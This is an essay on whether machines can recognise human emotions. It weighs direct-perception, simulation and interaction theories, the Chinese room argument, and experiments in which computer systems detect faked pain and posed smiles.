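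Defenders of direct perception usually make the stronger claim that we see the emotion itself and not merely a sign of it. McNeill quotes the philosopher Rowland Stout's claim that we can "literally perceive someone's anger in his face", but points out that the word "in" weakens it. Perseus saw Medusa in his polished shield without turning to stone, so seeing her in the shield did not count as seeing her. Similarly, we may see only the expression and learn of the anger through it. But McNeill tentatively defends the simpler view that we sometimes see the anger itself. One of his reasons is that we can notice anger behind a smile meant to hide it, even though a smile is the wrong signal for anger.

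Krueger argues that expressions are parts of emotions, citing people with Moebius syndrome, who have facial paralysis from birth. Many of them describe their emotional lives as muted. One woman said she had no emotions as a child and came to feel them only after copying the expressive behaviour of people she saw on holiday in Spain. Krueger concludes that when the expression is missing, part of the emotion is missing. But these reports do not settle the matter, because feelings might also fade if expressions only helped to cause them.

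If Krueger is right that part of sadness is visible, light from that part reaches a camera just as it reaches an eye, so a machine has less to infer. A defender of direct perception who wants to exclude machines has to add Wittgenstein's requirement of familiarity with human life.

Butterfill asks what evidence could show that people ever perceptually experience one another's mental states. People's reports of what they see are not enough, since viewers of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes' motives. Butterfill looks instead to categorical perception, the boundary effect that Dailey and colleagues studied with blended faces. People do at least some of this sorting by emotion within about 200 milliseconds and without deliberate attention, which suggests that they are not just thinking about the faces. So far as he knows, though, only for happy and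 fearful faces is there both brain and behavioural evidence that the sorting is perceptual.

Even this would show only that people perceive expressions. Butterfill also wants evidence that information about a person's emotion helps the viewer to categorize the expression and so affects what the viewer expects to see. He compares these expectations to the way we still expect a whole triangle when a thumb covers part of a drawn one, even if we know that the hidden part is missing. Some evidence supports the further step, since some of the processes involved in having an emotion also occur when people watch others express it. But he concludes that we probably cannot yet know whether anyone perceptually experiences another person's emotions.

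This makes it premature to say that machines lack a kind of perception that people have. The network built by Dailey and colleagues also showed the boundary effect, so the effect cannot be what separates seeing an expression from merely sorting it. A follower of Wittgenstein could reply that Butterfill is asking about experiences and the processes behind them, while "seeing the hesitancy" describes how someone responds to a person. That reply seems fair, but if it is right, the case against machines depends almost entirely on their lack of familiarity with human life.

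### Learning from records of life

Kismet lacked that familiarity with human life. It could detect faces and some tones of voice, but it had no information about what people quarrel over or why they go to weddings. Today's multimodal models learn from vast records of human life, including novels, letters, arguments and films. Such a model can suggest why a guest might hesitate over a second helping, apply the word "hesitant" to a knock or an email, and advise the host not to insist. Its concept of hesitancy has many of the connections that pattern H lacks, so Proudfoot's verdict on Kismet does not automatically apply to these models.

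According to an article from LMU Munich, language models with more than about a billion parameters can reproduce concepts connected with the body quite well, perhaps because people put so much about those concepts into words, but text omits the gestures and facial expressions people use to communicate. Video can supply some of what is missing, although a film of a dinner party won't necessarily show that the guests quarrelled the year before.

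Monk's essay unexpectedly supports the idea that reading people can be learned from records. He says that the greatest sensitivity to people is typically found in the work of artists, musicians and novelists rather than in psychology. Wittgenstein's favourite novel was *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Father Zossima can tell at a glance why a stranger has come to see him. Wittgenstein said that there really had been people like that. If novels can teach us to read people, then some of the necessary familiarity with human life must be obtainable from text.

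The obvious reply is that readers bring their own lives to a novel. They have hesitated themselves, and other people have pressed them to decide. A historian can learn the manners of a past royal court from letters, but has also lived in a society. No one has ever learned about human life from records alone, so we can't tell from human cases how much can be learned that way.

The answer also depends on why taking part in human life is supposed to matter. It may matter because it gives us information, as when a guest takes offence and we realise that we misread him. A model might get that information from enough records of such mistakes, or from people who correct it in conversation. But if only a participant in a shared life can see hesitancy, no number of records would be enough.

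Recent work on language models that draws on Wittgenstein often emphasises participation. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people talk to a language model, only the human judges whether the model's words are correct and answers for the consequences. To take part fully in a language game, Wittgenstein's term for the use of words within a shared activity, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction. Fenoglio treats this openness as a position in a practice, not an ability, so a more capable model would be no closer to having it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

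This argument is more about a machine's standing than about whether it perceives as we do. Someone who never has to answer for a judgement could still notice that a guest was hesitating. Fenoglio would need a further argument to show that recognising hesitation depends on being accountable to others.

Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, describes asking ChatGPT for songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria". Early suggestions seemed random, and later ones were closer but did not broaden his taste. His friends also make bad suggestions, but he can laugh at these, and the conversation continues because the friends trust one another and share a background. ChatGPT's bad suggestions became tedious. Beran is careful not to draw conclusions about what chatbots can do, and one listener's disappointment would be weak evidence anyway. He attributes the difference to the relationship and to people's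 attitudes towards chatbots, so his account leaves open whether a model could recognise the mood.

Philosophers who start from Wittgenstein reach different conclusions. Beran reports that Gubelmann sees no obstacle in principle to language models mastering language, because mastering a language consists in using it. Williams argues that treating a chatbot as a person is parasitic on how we treat people.

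There is also some evidence that machines can take part in shared practices of their own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began without a language and developed one while working on joint tasks. They used their signals consistently and in ways that others could check. According to the paper, this satisfies Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game. But the agents' practice did not include human social occasions such as dinner parties, so it would not have made them familiar with human hesitancy.

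On this view, machines would need some part in human life to see an expression. In *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, Penco (2024) mentions a suggestion from 1986 that our interaction with robots may bring them into our form of life. If so, how people treat a machine could matter as much as what it has learned. A household robot whose owner scolds it for clearing a guest's plate before he has decided whether he is finished would then be closer to taking part in human life than a model that had only watched films of dinner parties.

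## The view that recognising feelings takes feeling and taking part

When its owner scolds it, a household robot may be taking some part in human life, but it presumably feels no shame. Simulation theorists think the lack of shame matters, because they hold that recognising a feeling requires having a similar one. Interaction theorists care more about the scolding and how the robot responds. Both views give a reason to doubt that a machine that labels faces correctly is doing what people do when they recognise feelings.

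### Producing a feeling in order to recognise it

In *Empathy and direct social perception*, Zahavi traces simulation theory back to Theodor Lipps, who argued in 1907 that we tend to reproduce an expression when we see it, that this brings on the feeling that normally goes with it, and that we then project the feeling onto the other person. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese has a modern version of this view, in which empathy is a form of inner imitation. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines simulation more broadly, as one process duplicating, replicating or resembling another in some significant respects. He suspects that seeing a frightened or disgusted face directly triggers the same type of emotional activity in the observer's brain.

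Adolphs (2006), in *How do we know the minds of others?*, explains how this might work for fear. Visual areas of the brain first build a detailed representation of the face. The amygdala then links it to a bodily state like the one the frightened person is presumably in, either by producing a real emotional response in the viewer's body or by directly activating the brain areas that keep track of the body. Activity in those areas provides the information that the other person is afraid. Adolphs treats reading people as inference, but he thinks part of that inference may involve the viewer's own body.

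In *Neuroscientific evidence for simulation and shared substrates in emotion recognition*, Heberlein and Atkinson describe the main alternative to simulation, which is that people learn to associate facial features, tones of voice and postures with what they know about emotions. A trained network like EMPATH does something similar. If simulation theorists are right about people, such a network uses a substitute for the method people use.

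### Patients who lose a feeling and its recognition

Disgust is convenient for testing whether the same parts of the brain produce a feeling and recognise it in others, because experimenters can produce it on demand. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009) describes a 2003 brain-imaging experiment in which people wore a mask while researchers puffed unpleasant smells into it. They also watched films of an actor sniffing a glass and looking disgusted. The smells and the films both activated a region around the front of the left insula, which lies folded inside the brain. If the same parts of the brain produce and recognise a feeling, damage to them should affect both abilities.

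The overlap is suggestive, but the scan measures activity in cubes of tissue about three millimetres across. Each cube contains many neurons, and different neurons may respond to the smell and to the actor's face. Patients provide better evidence that the region matters. Two people whose brain damage included this region could not feel disgust and had difficulty recognising it in others.

Two patients are a small sample, and the region does not seem to be specific to disgust. When researchers showed people films of happy, fearful and disgusted faces, it responded to all three without significant differences. *Impaired Emotion Recognition after Left Hemispheric Stroke* describes a detective who became very bad at recognising fear after a stroke damaged the back of his left insula and some neighbouring areas. *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions* does provide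 evidence of specialisation, linking the recognition of disgust to the left insula and of fear to the right amygdala in people with a form of dementia. But these results are about recognition, and the simulation theorist needs evidence that feeling and recognition fail together.

The case for the amygdala has weakened considerably. Heberlein and Atkinson report a comparison of nine people with damage to both amygdalae, in which only four had trouble recognising fear and four had trouble recognising anger. The patient whose recognition of fear recovered when experimenters told her to look at the eyes is a further difficulty. Looking there should not have helped if she needed her amygdalae to produce a copy of the fear. According to Bastiaansen and colleagues, she could also recognise fear in voices and postures.

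It is unclear whether such patients lose the feeling. One person with damage to both amygdalae kept a daily record of emotions for a month that showed normal levels of fear and anxiety. But another described much adversity in her life without any sign of distress, and clinicians who did not know about her brain damage thought she lacked a normal sense of danger. Heberlein and Atkinson suspect that questionnaires may miss changes that patients do not notice in themselves.

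The best lesion evidence for simulation comes from a study of 108 patients with damage to various parts of the brain. Damage to the right somatosensory cortex, which registers sensations from the body, made people worse at recognising emotions from faces, especially when it affected the part that represents the face. But as Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) point out in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, the same study found no link between recognising expressions and damage to the brain's motor areas. These results fit better with the idea that observers register how an expression would feel than with the idea that they prepare to make it.

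### Shared pain and copied faces

Some of the evidence of shared activity concerns pain. Researchers were recording from a single neuron in the anterior cingulate cortex of a patient awaiting brain surgery when an experimenter accidentally pricked herself. The neuron responded as though she had pricked the patient. In a later experiment, women lay in a scanner while a symbol on a screen showed when their partners were receiving a painful shock. Some of the brain areas that had responded to the women's own pain also responded to the symbol.

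These women learned from the symbol that their partners were in pain, so the shared activity was a response to knowing about the pain and could not have been how they found out. Michael and Fardo (2014), in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?*, examine one theory that empathy requires both people to have a similar feeling, and conclude that the available data do not distinguish it from rival theories.

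People's faces also respond to the faces they see. Electrodes on the skin pick up small contractions of the matching muscles in the viewer's face, even when an expression appears too briefly for the viewer to notice it. In *Emotional mimicry signals pain empathy as evidenced by facial electromyography*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2015) found that 64 observers frowned more at videos of people receiving injections than at videos of people being brushed with a cotton bud. Among the 30 who saw the whole scene, those who described themselves as more sympathetic frowned more (r = 0.44). The 34 who saw only an arm or a face showed no such correlation. The researchers did not test whether people who frowned more were better at recognising pain.

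Other researchers have tested whether mimicry helps by interfering with it. In at least one study, people did worse at recognising emotions while holding a pencil between their teeth, which forces the cheeks into something like a smile. *Inducing a Concurrent Motor Load Reduces Categorization Precision for Facial Expressions* reports that people also sorted blended smiles less precisely while their own muscles were busy. However, in an experiment by Hess and Blairy, people mimicked expressions, but those who mimicked more were no better at recognising them.

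Vannuscorps and colleagues accept that the motor system can influence how we see faces, but deny that this makes it necessary. Similarly, watching a speaker's lips changes what we hear, but hearing speech doesn't require eyesight. They also suggest that we may copy an expression only after recognising it, perhaps to show sympathy. The evidence that we mimic expressions is therefore good, the evidence that mimicry sometimes helps us recognise them is moderate, and the evidence that we need it is poor.

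### Recognising expressions without being able to make them

People with Moebius syndrome provide a more direct test, because many of them have never been able to smile or frown. In an earlier study, 37 people with the syndrome did about as well as 37 people without it at choosing the right emotion for photographs of faces. Defenders of simulation replied that matching photographs to words is easy without time pressure, and that copying the expression may matter only when the task is hard.

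Vannuscorps and colleagues therefore set 11 people with the syndrome and 25 highly educated young adults five harder tasks:

- naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds
- naming an expression shown for one second
- naming emotions in video clips, some of them at only 40% of full intensity
- judging states such as suspicion from the eyes alone
- telling spontaneous smiles from forced ones

A score counted as normal if it was no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average. Two of the 11 participants scored normally on every task. These two also tended to confuse the same emotions as the comparison group did, which suggests that they were using similar cues. One of them was among the most severely paralysed participants. When members of the comparison group watched videos of this participant trying to make six expressions, they could not tell which expression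 the participant was attempting.

Two successes out of 11 is a better result than it may sound. About a fifth of unaffected people would miss the standard on any one task, so if the scores were unrelated, only about a third would reach it on all five. The syndrome can also affect eyesight and perception, and seven of the nine who fell short did as badly or worse at recognising who a face belonged to, or at recognising emotion in speech. Their trouble with expressions may therefore have had little to do with being unable to make them.

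One clear exception would refute the claim that people must copy an expression with their own facial muscles, or prepare to, in order to recognise it efficiently. The two participants seem to be such exceptions, but they do not show that other people recognise faces without copying them. Someone who has never been able to smile may have learned to rely more on vision. Vannuscorps and colleagues think this unlikely because the participants' pattern of errors was so similar to other people's, though different processes can produce similar errors.

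A simulation theorist could also say that people copy expressions with whatever parts of the body they can use. Bastiaansen and colleagues describe people born without hands who, when they watched someone use a hand, showed activity in the brain areas for their own feet and mouths. Perhaps a person with a paralysed face similarly uses the brain areas for other parts of the body. But if almost any bodily activity counts as simulation, the theory becomes hard to test.

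A more serious limit is that people with facial paralysis still have emotions. Some of those Krueger discusses described theirs as muted, but Vannuscorps and colleagues tested how well their participants recognised emotions, not how strongly they felt them. Their results are much stronger evidence against the idea that we must copy a face to read it than against the idea that we must be able to feel fear to recognise it.

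### Understanding people by responding to them

All these experiments make the participant an onlooker. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, the leading interaction theorist, thinks this leaves out the main way we understand one another. Infants and their parents respond to each other's expressions and movements long before the child could have any theory about other minds. Towards the end of their first year, infants also begin to attend to things together with other people and to learn, from what people do with those things, what they want. *In defense of phenomenological approaches to social cognition* (Gallagher, 2012) adds communication and storytelling to these bodily exchanges, since stories teach us why people act as they do.

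When a guest hesitates over a second helping, the host can lift the spoon and wait without first deciding what the guest feels. If the guest laughs and holds out the plate, the two of them have worked out together that the guest wants more. An observer watching a recording might have guessed this too, but could not have offered the food to find out.

The patient who didn't look at people's eyes partly supports this view. Once the experimenters stopped telling her to look, she went back to not looking, and her difficulty recognising fear returned. She had not noticed the problem and never asked how well she was doing. Adolphs concludes that she had lost a normal way of exploring her surroundings, and that our knowledge of other people depends partly on where we look and what we ask them. But he thinks this exploration adds to perception and inference rather than replacing them.

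On a modest interaction theory, responding to people helps us find out about them. Machines could do this too, by asking a question or by offering something and watching what happens. Even the robot Kismet drew back when a man came too close, and he apologised. On a more ambitious interaction theory, the exchange is itself part of the understanding, so a system that sorts recorded faces does not understand anyone, however accurate it is, while a robot that could keep up its side of an exchange might.

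### Jacob's dilemma

Gallagher and Zahavi also think that, face to face, we can often directly perceive what someone feels. The philosopher Pierre Jacob objected to this in 2011, and Zahavi's paper is a reply. Jacob argues that if an expression is only an effect of an emotion, someone who sees the expression has not seen the emotion. But if the expression is the emotion, the view becomes behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states consist of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He also points out that a disgusted face can look like a face in pain, so observers need to know something about the situation to tell them apart. He thinks recognition that depends on context cannot be direct.

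Zahavi replies that an expression can be part of an emotion without being the whole of it, so we can see some of a person's mental life while much of it remains hidden. He thinks Jacob's account suits a poker player whose twitching eye shows that he is nervous, but not a patient who screams during surgery without anaesthetic. He also denies that relying on context makes our access to feelings indirect. An experienced wine taster notices flavours that a novice misses, and we don't conclude that the taster has only indirect access to the wine. By "direct" Zahavi means that the observer attends to the feeling itself, whereas someone who sees a dozen empty beer bottles and concludes that a friend is drunk starts from the bottles.

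This answers the charge of behaviourism, because seeing part of something does not imply that there is nothing more to it. But it does not explain how an observer gets from the visible part of an emotion to the rest, which might happen through unconscious inference or simulation. Jacob says that simulation normally happens outside awareness, so our failure to notice it is no evidence against it. *Direct perception and simulation* goes further, arguing that the theory of empathy Jacob developed with Frédérique de Vignemont is compatible with direct perception, since the two assign empathy different roles.

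Zahavi also thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. Simulation theorists want to know how we tell which state someone is in. Zahavi is also interested in how we come to treat someone as having a mind at all, which he thinks comes first and is much more certain. People at a party may wonder whether a guest is bored, but they don't wonder whether the guest is an automaton. EMPATH, by contrast, cannot distinguish a person from a realistic mask and would assign an emotion to both. People also make mistakes here, though, since they see motives in moving triangles.

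### The operator in the room

Searle's objection would apply even to a machine that distinguished people from masks by running a program. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing he can't read and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions, written in Chinese, about a story that is also in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

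The thought experiment can easily be adapted to faces. Suppose an operator in a windowless room receives a list of 4,096 numbers. They record the brightness of the points in a picture of a face, but nobody has told him this. He multiplies and adds as his rule book instructs, following the design of Churchland's imaginary network, and then passes out a card with one of five shapes on it. People outside know that the triangle stands for fear. Even if he gives the right answer as often as anyone does, he does not know that he is sorting faces or that somebody is frightened.

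The operator knows what fear is and might recognise it at once if he saw the picture, but his feelings play no part in the calculation. If a person can carry out the whole procedure without recognising any emotion, following the procedure cannot be enough for recognising one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies to Searle. According to the systems reply, the operator is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the operator could memorise the rules, do the sums in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still recognise nothing.

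In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy agrees that the person doesn't understand Chinese but thinks that the process in the person's head does, provided certain other conditions for understanding are met. Searle thinks this sort of reply begs the question, because the only reason to credit the process with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

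Searle is right that correct answers do not prove understanding, but the operator's ignorance does not show that nothing in the system recognises fear. People have no access to most of what goes on in their own heads, including whatever allows them to recognise a face. The five-card case is also an easy one for Searle, because nothing happens as a result of the triangle, and even a functionalist would require more than that.

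In the robot reply, the numbers come from a camera on a robot, and the operator's cards make the robot step back, speak softly or fetch help. This supplies some of what is missing. Searle answers that the operator still doesn't know what he is doing, since to him the cards are only shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, that a program is not enough by itself, because they accept that it also needs the right causal connections with the world.

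Interaction theorists can accept that concession, since they never thought that sorting symbols was enough. They could add that the frightened person is dealing with the robot, not with the operator Searle asks about, and that what matters is how the robot and the person respond to each other. The robot's case may also be stronger when the task is reading faces rather than Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness and desires of a dog without understanding language, and a dog seems able to tell that its owner is angry.

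Searle considers the brain a machine that thinks, and he accepts that another machine with the same causal powers could think too. If he is right, a program alone can't recognise fear, but an artificial system of some other kind might.

### Whether feeling is the only way

Even if simulation theorists are right that people recognise feelings by feeling, it does not follow that this is the only way to recognise them. A parent can find out that a baby's bath is too hot by dipping in an elbow and feeling the heat, but a thermometer gives the same information without feeling anything.

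Someone could object that the thermometer does not recognise that the water would hurt the baby. Similarly, a machine that had never been afraid might sort frightened faces without understanding what was wrong with the people in them. This objection depends on the premise that recognising fear includes knowing what it is like to be afraid. Studies of brain damage and mimicry can't establish that premise, because they concern how people arrive at an answer, not what should count as recognition.

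Jacob's own account doesn't require the premise either. He says that empathy involves a feeling similar to the other person's, but that reading someone's mind requires only attributing the right state to them. Zahavi gives the example of someone who sees another person's anger and reacts with fear. The frightened person has recognised the anger but responded with a different feeling. A simulation theorist could say that a trace of anger came before the fear, but would need evidence of this.

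Even if recognising feelings did require simulating them, machines might be able to do so. Goldman says that a simulation must resemble the original in significant respects, and Zahavi complains that everything resembles everything else in some respect. An artificial system could simulate fear if the relevant respect is what fear does, such as making an animal alert and ready to flee, but a machine without consciousness could not if the simulation has to feel like fear.

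Evidence from people with Moebius syndrome cannot settle whether recognising emotions requires feeling, because they have feelings. An unfeeling machine that read emotions as well as people do would look like a counterexample only to those who already accept that its correct answers count as recognition. Others could say that it was merely sorting expressions. Simulation theorists also make a claim that is easier to test. They expect simulation to matter most in difficult cases, particularly in telling a felt smile from an acted one. If so, that task should be especially hard for a machine with no feelings and no face of its own.

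## Can machines tell felt emotion from acted emotion?

The evidence so far goes against the simulation theorists' prediction. In the best-known test, a computer system with no feelings told real from faked pain 85% of the time, while people, who know what pain is like, did no better than guessing. Newer systems score higher at telling real smiles from fake ones. But these scores come from laboratories where researchers asked people to pose, which may be quite different from acting happy in company.

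### What counts as acting

Wittgenstein thought that pretending takes more than the right movements. In the *Investigations*, he says we might teach a dog to howl as if it were in pain, but the surroundings needed for real pretence would be missing. J. L. Austin made a related point in *Pretending* (1958) with the example of a man who pretends to clean the windows of a house while he takes note of the valuables inside. The man is pretending even if the windows end up clean, because the cleaning hides what he is really doing. If Wittgenstein and Austin are right, we can't tell from movements alone whether someone is pretending, because we also need to know what the person is trying to do.

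Many everyday expressions are hard to class as either felt or acted. A guest may smile politely at a stranger without feeling joy, deciding to smile, or deceiving anyone. An actor may cry on stage by remembering a death in the family. The sadness is real, although the actor produced it deliberately, and a spectator who thinks it is about the character's troubles is mistaken. A woman who learns she got a job while sitting next to a colleague who wanted it may hide her joy completely, leaving no expression to detect.

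These cases are awkward because feeling an emotion and making an expression on purpose are separate matters. For smiles, there are four combinations:

| | Feels happy | Does not feel happy |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles without meaning to | Laughs at a joke | Smiles out of embarrassment |
| Smiles on purpose | Likes a present and smiles broadly so that the giver will notice | Smiles because a photographer asks |

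Experiments on smiles mostly compare people who are watching something funny with people who are smiling on request. A system could tell these groups apart by detecting whether a smile was deliberate, without detecting happiness. It would then wrongly class someone who smiles involuntarily from embarrassment as happy, and someone who smiles deliberately to show they like a present as unhappy.

### Nerves, eyes and timing

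Deliberate expressions should look different from spontaneous ones because the two reach the face through different pathways from the brain. Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, write that deliberate movements start in the motor strip of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while spontaneous ones seem to start in deeper areas. The cortical pathway acts more strongly on certain muscles of the lower face, and the deeper pathway on certain muscles of the upper face. Spontaneous expressions tend to be smooth and symmetrical, and posed ones less smooth and more variable. Zanelli, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Truth in Pain*, add that genuine expressions usually last two to four seconds, whereas deliberate ones start and stop abruptly and stay at their peak for too long.

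These differences could show that a smile was deliberate, but not that a spontaneous smile was happy. Pawlus, Smolka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coupling deep and handcrafted features to assess smile genuineness* that a spontaneous smile can also come from sadness, fear or embarrassment.

The most famous cue is the Duchenne marker, named after the nineteenth-century French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne. The marker appears when the muscle that circles the eye raises the cheek and crinkles the skin at the eye's outer corner. *Expression Authenticity* describes the traditional view that some facial muscles move only when a person feels the emotion, never at will. If this were true of the muscle around the eye, the marker would prove that a smiling person felt the emotion.

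That claim has not held up. In *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?* (2009), Krumhuber and Manstead compared people who smiled at amusing material with people who posed a smile on instruction, and raised cheeks were about as common in both groups. Research on pain also suggests that people can raise their cheeks on purpose. In the experiment by Littlewort and colleagues, seven of 26 people raised their cheeks clearly more when faking pain than when feeling it, and only four did the opposite.

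The marker may still be useful as one cue among several, but some researchers rely on it more heavily. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, sampled 761 pictures from two large collections that are supposed to show natural expressions, and judged 40.9% to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised. If Krumhuber and Manstead are right, this test probably misclassified some posed and some natural smiles. For other expressions, Khan and Stinson looked for recognisable actors, plain backgrounds, and people facing the camera in bright artificial light, which seem more reliable signs of posing.

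### Ice water and faked pain

Pain is easier to study than happiness, because experimenters can cause it on demand. In an experiment published in 2014, Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed people who were holding an arm in ice water and people who were only pretending to be in pain. They showed the clips to 205 observers, according to University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014).

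*Decoding Fake Pain*, published by the International Association for the Study of Pain, describes an experiment in which observers watched clips and judged whether the pain was real. They were right 51% of the time. The researchers then trained observers on pairs of clips of the same person, telling them which clip was fake, but this raised accuracy only to about 55%.

The researchers also ran the clips through the Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox, a program that measures the movements of facial muscles in video. With these measurements, a trained classifier was right 85% of the time. Mueller explains in *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People* that no single muscle gave the fakers away. The best clue was how and when the mouth opened. Fakers opened their mouths too regularly and with too little variation.

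The two-pathway account does not obviously predict this regularity. If deliberate movements are more variable, we might expect a faker's mouth to open less regularly than that of someone in pain. Perhaps each of the faker's movements is jerky, but the movements follow a steady rhythm because the person is repeating an act. Regular mouth movements are a useful cue in these clips, but without an explanation it is hard to know whether they would also help detect other kinds of faked pain.

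An earlier experiment by members of the same team shows in more detail how such a system works and how easy it is to exaggerate its advantage over people. Littlewort and colleagues filmed 26 students who each kept a forearm in water for three separate minutes. For the first two, the water was a comfortable 20°C, and in the second the students tried to convince an imagined expert that they were in pain. For the third, the water was 3°C, which caused real pain.

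A program scored every frame of the video for 20 facial movements, such as lowering the brow. A second program learned from 25 of the students which patterns of movement went with faking, and the researchers then tested it on the remaining student. They did this 26 times, leaving out a different student each time, so that the program was always tested on someone new.

The system scored 88% and 170 untrained observers scored 49%, but on different tasks. The observers had to say whether each clip was real or faked, whereas the system was scored on choosing between a real clip and a faked one, which is easier. If both clips show a student who always pulls dramatic faces, an observer might call each of them faked and be right only half the time, while someone who knows that exactly one is faked only has to decide which is more dramatic. A later review, *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health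 Assessment*, gives the two percentages side by side as though they measured the same thing.

The researchers also tried several methods on the same 26 students. An earlier one scored only 0.72, equivalent to choosing correctly between two clips 72% of the time, so the final figure may be partly due to picking the method that happened to do best.

Another limitation is that all 26 students faked pain before they had felt it. The team filmed a second group in the opposite order but left it for a later paper because they considered acting from a fresh memory of pain a fundamentally different task. Acting from memory is also more realistic, since a patient who exaggerates an injury has often felt that pain.

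### Why observers do badly

People may do badly on such tests partly because they mistake a strong expression for a real one. In *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, Fernandes-Magalhaes, Carpio and colleagues (2022) filmed 68 people reacting to a painful laser pulse, reacting to painful pressure on a finger, and posing an expression of pain. Students watched 0.8-second clips and said whether the pain was real. They called the posed faces real 63% of the time, but the faces of people in pain only 56.4% of the time for the laser and 57.1% for the pressure. With equal numbers of real and posed clips, they would have been right about 47% of the time, slightly less often than by guessing.

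The students also rated the posed pain as more intense, perhaps because the researchers had asked for pain of 5 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, which could well be more than the laser or the pressure caused. Coders saw a lowered brow in about three-quarters of the posed clips and just under half of the others. Raised cheeks did not distinguish posed pain from pressure pain, appearing in 64% of the posed clips and 63% of the pressure clips. Clips of less than a second are also too short to show the rhythm of repeated movements, which was the best clue in the ice-water experiment.

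People seem to notice more when they aren't asked to spot fakes. Zanelli and colleagues showed 24 women clips of real, faked and suppressed pain without telling them that some people were pretending. On a scale of 0 to 10, the women rated the faked expressions as more intense than the real ones (5.2 against 4.2), but thought the people really in pain were suffering more (4.0 against 3.5). They apparently distinguished how strong an expression was from how strong the pain was, perhaps using what Wittgenstein called imponderable evidence. The difference is small, though, and the researchers had kept only the clips that three earlier judges rated most consistently, which may have made the difference easier to see.

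In the same experiment, people who suppressed their reaction to real pain received an average pain rating of 3.2, compared with 1.5 for people with neutral faces who had felt only a light touch. They therefore hid their pain only partly.

Simulation theorists could find some support in this, because observers' feelings may help them judge the clips in ways that a direct question doesn't reveal. But the system in the ice-water experiment sorted the clips well without any feelings.

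### Classifying smiles

Smile researchers have far more videos. The largest collection, UvA-NEMO, contains 1,240 videos of 400 people aged 8 to 76. Hasan, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *HadaSmileNet*, trained a neural network on these videos with the help of measurements that earlier researchers designed to track the lips, eyes and cheeks through a smile.

To measure the lips, the system finds the midpoint between the corners of the mouth in the first frame. In each later frame, it adds the distances from that point to the two corners and divides the total by twice the mouth's original width. The score is 0.5 for a mouth at rest and 0.6 for one that has widened evenly by a fifth. The system also measures how far the eyelids open or close and how far the cheeks rise. It then divides the smile into its beginning, peak and end, and calculates 25 figures for each region of the face in each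 phase, including durations, speeds and accelerations, for a total of 225.

The network also learns its own description of the smile from 478 points on the face. During training, the system multiplies this description, number by number, by another based on the 225 measurements, which strengthens some of the learned features and weakens others. The trained network no longer needs the measurements.

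The system classified 88.7% of the UvA-NEMO smiles correctly when tested only on people whose videos it had not seen in training. Accuracy fell to 81.9% without the cheek measurements, to 84.5% without the eyes, and only to 87.6% without the lips. The area around the eyes therefore carries information about whether a smile is posed, even though the Duchenne marker is not proof by itself. Accuracy also fell to 83.2% without the durations, so timing matters too. A 2017 method had scored higher, at 93.9%, but someone had to mark the first points on the face by hand.

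Hasan and colleagues also tested the system on three smaller collections, where its scores look almost perfect. The table compares these scores with the score for always giving the more common answer and with the system's scores after training only on UvA-NEMO.

| Collection | Genuine smiles | Posed smiles | Always giving the more common answer | HadaSmileNet | HadaSmileNet trained only on UvA-NEMO |
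|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UvA-NEMO | 597 | 643 | 51.9% | 88.7% | – |
| MMI | 138 | 49 | 73.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| SPOS | 66 | 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| BBC | 10 | 10 | 50.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

The 100% on the BBC collection means very little, because each of its 20 clips is worth five percentage points. On SPOS, a system that called every smile genuine would be right 82.5% of the time. The genuine smiles in MMI come from only nine people, and its genuine and posed clips differ in resolution and frame rate, so a system could do well by recognising the type of recording.

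The last column is more impressive, because a network trained only on UvA-NEMO did very well on MMI with no chance to learn which MMI recordings were genuine. The frame rate might have helped a little. The genuine MMI clips have 29 frames a second and the posed ones 25, so the same movement looks slightly slower from frame to frame in a genuine clip, and a gentle start is one sign of a felt smile. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole result, and the system also did well on SPOS, where the frame rate was the same throughout. These systems have probably learned something general about how posed smiles differ from spontaneous ones.

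Small differences between published scores are less trustworthy. When Pawlus and colleagues reran the published code of an earlier network, RealSmileNet, on UvA-NEMO, they got 74.4% instead of the reported 82.1%, and found that the network was fitting the training videos too closely. Their own system, which combines RealSmileNet with measurements of facial muscles, reached 81.8%.

These systems each do a single job, while general multimodal models can do many. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares 20 such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recognising facial expressions. High scores on this task may have nothing to do with detecting acting, because a model could name the emotion on every face without being able to tell which expressions were acted.

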